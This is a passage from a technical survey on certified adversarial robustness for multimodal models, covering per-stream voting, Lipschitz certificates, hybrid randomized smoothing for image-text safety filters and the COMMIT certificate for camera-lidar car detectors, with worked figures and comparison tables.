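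They also describe a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. This uses votes that went to other answers and can extend the guarantee when there are many models. With three streams, the guarantee still requires a unanimous vote, because an attacker can reverse a two-to-one vote in both rounds.

Separate voting cannot use information that depends on combining streams. In the earlier exclusive-or example, where the answer depends on whether two bits differ, each single-stream model could only guess. Certified accuracy also cannot exceed the accuracy of the weakest single-stream model, since all three must be right. With the single-stream networks that Yang, Lin and colleagues trained, this limits certified accuracy to 59.3% on film-review sentiment and 12.1% on kitchen actions. Their odd-one-out network kept at least 66.1% and 16.8% accuracy under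 PGD attacks, but its robustness is not proved.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another kind of certificate covers small changes to a stream and needs no voting. It uses each branch's Lipschitz constant, the measure of sensitivity introduced in the section on reconstruction. In *SAGG*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive such a certificate for networks with separate branches and a linear final layer. If branch $v$ has Lipschitz constant $\ell_v$ and the final layer's weights for it have norm $\|W_v\|$, a change $\delta_v$ to the branch's input moves any class's score by at most $L_v\|\delta_v\|$, where $L_v = \|W_v\|\,\ell_v$.

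The attack may lower the correct class's score by this amount and raise another class's score by as much. When only stream $v$ changes, the answer is therefore safe if

$$\|\delta_v\| < \frac{\text{margin}}{2L_v},$$

where the margin is the gap between the correct score and the next-highest score.

Zhang and Zhang report an average margin of 2.67 on Kinetics-Sounds and constants of 4.83 for the sound branch and 4.26 for the video branch. If the final layer's norms were both 1, the network would tolerate changes of size 0.28 to the sound alone or 0.31 to the video alone. Their formula would guarantee tolerance of only 0.15 per stream if both changed at once by the same amount.

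SAGG is a method for training on data in which the damaged stream varies from example to example. It skips an example if any stream's features are unusually large or small, so that the damage does not affect the weights. In the experiments, this raised the average radius for equal changes to both streams from 0.073 with ordinary training to 0.185. The certificate would apply to any network of the same design, however it was trained.

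The reported radii are not strict certificates, however, because Zhang and Zhang estimated the Lipschitz constants from the branches' slopes at validation examples. A branch may be steeper elsewhere, which would make the true constant larger and the true radius smaller. A proof needs an upper bound on the constant. Multiplying the bounds for individual layers gives one, but it is often far too loose. If each of 18 layers could double a difference in its input, the product would be 262,144, and the guaranteed radius would be close to zero.

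The bound from Yang, Wei and colleagues, introduced in the first section, has a similar form but uses the difference between two classes' weights instead of bounding each class's score separately. For attacks on one stream, this makes the guaranteed radius at least 1.41 times as large, given the same branches and weights. They too note that determining the constants takes a lot of computation, and they tested their trained networks with attacks instead of reporting certified radii.

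### Certificates for images with text

Many recent certificates use randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly noised copies of an input and combines its answers. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to an attacker who slightly changes an image and also adds words to a text. The extended method randomly replaces text tokens (words or parts of words) and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

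Separate certificates for the two inputs would not cover this attacker, who can corrupt both at once. In the earlier linear example, a prediction with a margin of 4.5 survives a full attack on either sensor alone but not on both. Separate certificates are enough against an attacker who can corrupt only one input, provided that both certificates apply to the same model.

One experiment tested the hybrid method on a safety filter, using image-text pairs from a collection of hateful memes. The filter judged each image and text harmless alone but unsafe together. A version of MMCert's sampling certified none of the pairs, because blanking out most of each input destroyed the combination that made them unsafe. The hybrid method certified 38% of them against an image change of total size 0.5 together with three added tokens, but almost none with five or more added tokens.

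Among 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average image radius was 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. These radii are large partly because of an unusual decision rule. The filter reports "unsafe" if the estimated chance of an unsafe verdict under noise exceeds 0.000046, about 1 in 22,000. For an attack on the image alone, the radius is

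$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p$ is the chance of an unsafe verdict on the clean input, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $p$ is one half and $\sigma$ is 1, the radius is 3.91 at this threshold but zero under an ordinary majority vote. Such a low threshold may also flag many harmless inputs. The certificate covers only "unsafe" verdicts, so it does not prevent an attacker from making a harmless message look unsafe.

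*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) smooths the image encoder of a multimodal language model. This guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and those of any attacked version whose total change stays within a given limit. The guarantee can certify an answer when the next step compares features by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. In the earlier CLIP example, the image had a similarity of 0.28 to "sheep" and 0.22 to "dog". Without more information about the text features, the guaranteed minimum would have to be about 0.9995 to keep "sheep" ahead.

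A guarantee about the encoder does not automatically extend to the text a language model generates. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, certifying the whole process, including fusion and text generation, remains difficult.

### A certificate for camera and lidar

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify car detectors against changes in the scene, such as the car ahead turning or moving further away. They divide the range of angles or distances into narrow slices, add noise to both sensors' data at the boundary points, and use the median output to bound the detector's output within each slice. The proof assumes that the data change no more inside a slice than between its ends, which they tested by experiment but did not prove.

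For each change, the table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which a detector provably kept detecting the car with at least 80% confidence. CLOCs combines a camera detector with a lidar detector, and FocalsConv also uses both sensors.

| Detector | Car turned up to 30° | Car 10 to 15 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only (MonoCon) | 75.81% | 27.42% |
| Lidar only (SECOND) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
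| CLOCs | 50.00% | 61.29% |
| FocalsConv | 100.00% | 0.00% |

Huang and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. Each fusion detector did worse than the camera-only detector on one of the two changes. CLOCs had a clearer advantage in placing the box accurately. It provably kept at least 50% overlap with the true box in 53.23% of scenes when the car turned and 48.39% when the distance varied, while the other three detectors scored zero over the full ranges.

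A low certified score does not always mean that an attack exists. With the car 10 to 12 metres away, the smoothed FocalsConv detector kept its confidence in 96.77% of scenes under the strongest attack tried, but the proof covered only 4.84% of scenes. Both sensors observe the real, moved car in these tests, so the results do not show whether one sensor can make up for false data from the other.

### What the guarantees cover and cost

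| Certificate | Attacks covered | Main requirement | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCert | A few changed elements in each stream | The model works on small samples | 100 passes per prediction in the tests |
| One vote per stream | Any change to up to $m$ streams | Each stream usually gives the answer alone | One pass per stream |
| Lipschitz bound | Small changes in one or all streams | Proven upper bounds on the branches' constants | One pass, once the constants are known |
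| Hybrid smoothing | A few added tokens and a small image change | The model works on noisy inputs | 10,000 passes, about 500 seconds |
| COMMIT | A car that turns or changes distance | Data change little within each slice | 600,000 noisy inputs to cover 60° of rotation |

None of the certificates for small changes comes close to covering the attack in the running example, which can change every camera pixel by 16/256. On a full-size KITTI image, that change has an L2 norm of about 74, roughly 20 times the average radius from hybrid smoothing. MMCert cannot certify anything either, since the attack may have changed every camera pixel it samples.

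Giving each stream one vote would cover this attack, however much the camera image changes. The loss in performance might be acceptable for cars, since detectors trained on any single stream scored between 87.0 and 92.9. But if a physical attack on the camera also corrupted the stereo depth map, the lead would have to exceed 4 votes, and three votes can give a lead of at most 3.
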